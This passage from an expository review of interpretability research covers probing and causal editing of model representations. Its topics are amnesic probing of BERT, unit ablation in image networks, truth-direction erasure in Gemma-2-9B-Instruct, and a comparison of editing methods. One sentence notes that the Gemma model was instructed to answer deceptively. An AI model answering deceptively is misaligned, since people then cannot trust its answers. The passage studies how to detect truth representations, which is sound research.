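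Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe shows only that the network encodes something correlated with the property, and suggest that the probe can't isolate what that is.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by erasing grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measuring how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier, removed its directions and repeated this until a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the commonest label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word prediction was about 94% accurate before any erasure. The results in per cent were:

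| Erased property | Directions removed | Commonest label | Probe before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
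| Grammatical relations | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt performance. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than the random removal did. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure, though with so few properties only a very strong correlation would have been detectable. Although the start of a phrase is a yes/no property, erasing it took 18 rounds, compared with one in the Othello test.

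Elazar and colleagues warn that their classifiers may rely on anything that correlates with the label, so erasure can remove other properties too. Erasure can also be incomplete. When they erased the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6–13 points. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which more powerful edits can be more complete but may also do more collateral damage.

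In image networks, the units that allow accurate decoding are only partly the same as the units the network uses. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units of four image networks into groups and switched off one group at a time. Switching off a group did the most damage when its units were both selective for the image class and strongly active, but selective groups allowed accurate decoding even when they were not very active.

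A single probe direction can also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues erased the whole truth direction from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the model's true-or-false answer changed for 18.1% of statements. The direction therefore has a causal effect. They then removed sets of 16 component directions instead:

| What they removed | Answers changed |
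|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| Components high on both lists: alignment with the probe and influence on the answer | 12.1% |
| Components most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| Random components | 0.7% |

The components most aligned with the probe moved its score about three times as far as those high on both lists, but changed only about half as many answers. A different set, chosen partly by how active each component was, changed 17.6% of answers. Probe weights can therefore help to find components that affect the answers, but alignment alone is a poor way to choose them. These results come from one layer of one model, which was instructed to answer deceptively.

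An edit may appear to have no effect because the steering method failed or because the test could not detect the effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws no causal conclusion because its steering method failed a check, changing none of 400 answers at the position where it should have worked. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), small pushes along a perfectly accurate probe's direction had no effect, but the model never answered truthfully before the pushes, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. The steering test by Sahoo and colleagues was too small to rule out a modest effect.

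### How precisely an edit changes its target

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares methods of editing by measuring how thoroughly an edit changes its target and how much it changes something else. In the test sentences, such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", BERT has to choose "locks" or "lock". The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the nuisance variable was the grammatical number of the nearer noun ("keys").

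They checked the edited activations with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two numbers are unrelated. Completeness, $C$, is how closely the validation probe's prediction for the target matches the intended result. Selectivity, $S$, is 1 if the prediction for the other noun doesn't change and 0 if it changes as much as possible. Reliability is their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$. For the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting, the results were:

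| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes the activation to the opposite value along linear probes' directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a non-linear probe to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases linear probes' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a small set of directions chosen together | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

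Elazar and colleagues used INLP. AlterRep uses the same classifiers, so the difference between the two methods comes from the operation each performs on the activations, though some of it may come from the scoring. Erasure counts as complete only if the validation probe predicts singular and plural with equal probability, but the validation probes were trained on real sentences, where every noun is one or the other. In layers 1 to 9, the non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep.

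At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. But even at its most reliable setting, it also changed the prediction for the other noun by 28% of the maximum. The probes that supplied its directions were trained on ordinary sentences, in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated, so confounding in those probes may explain part of this change.
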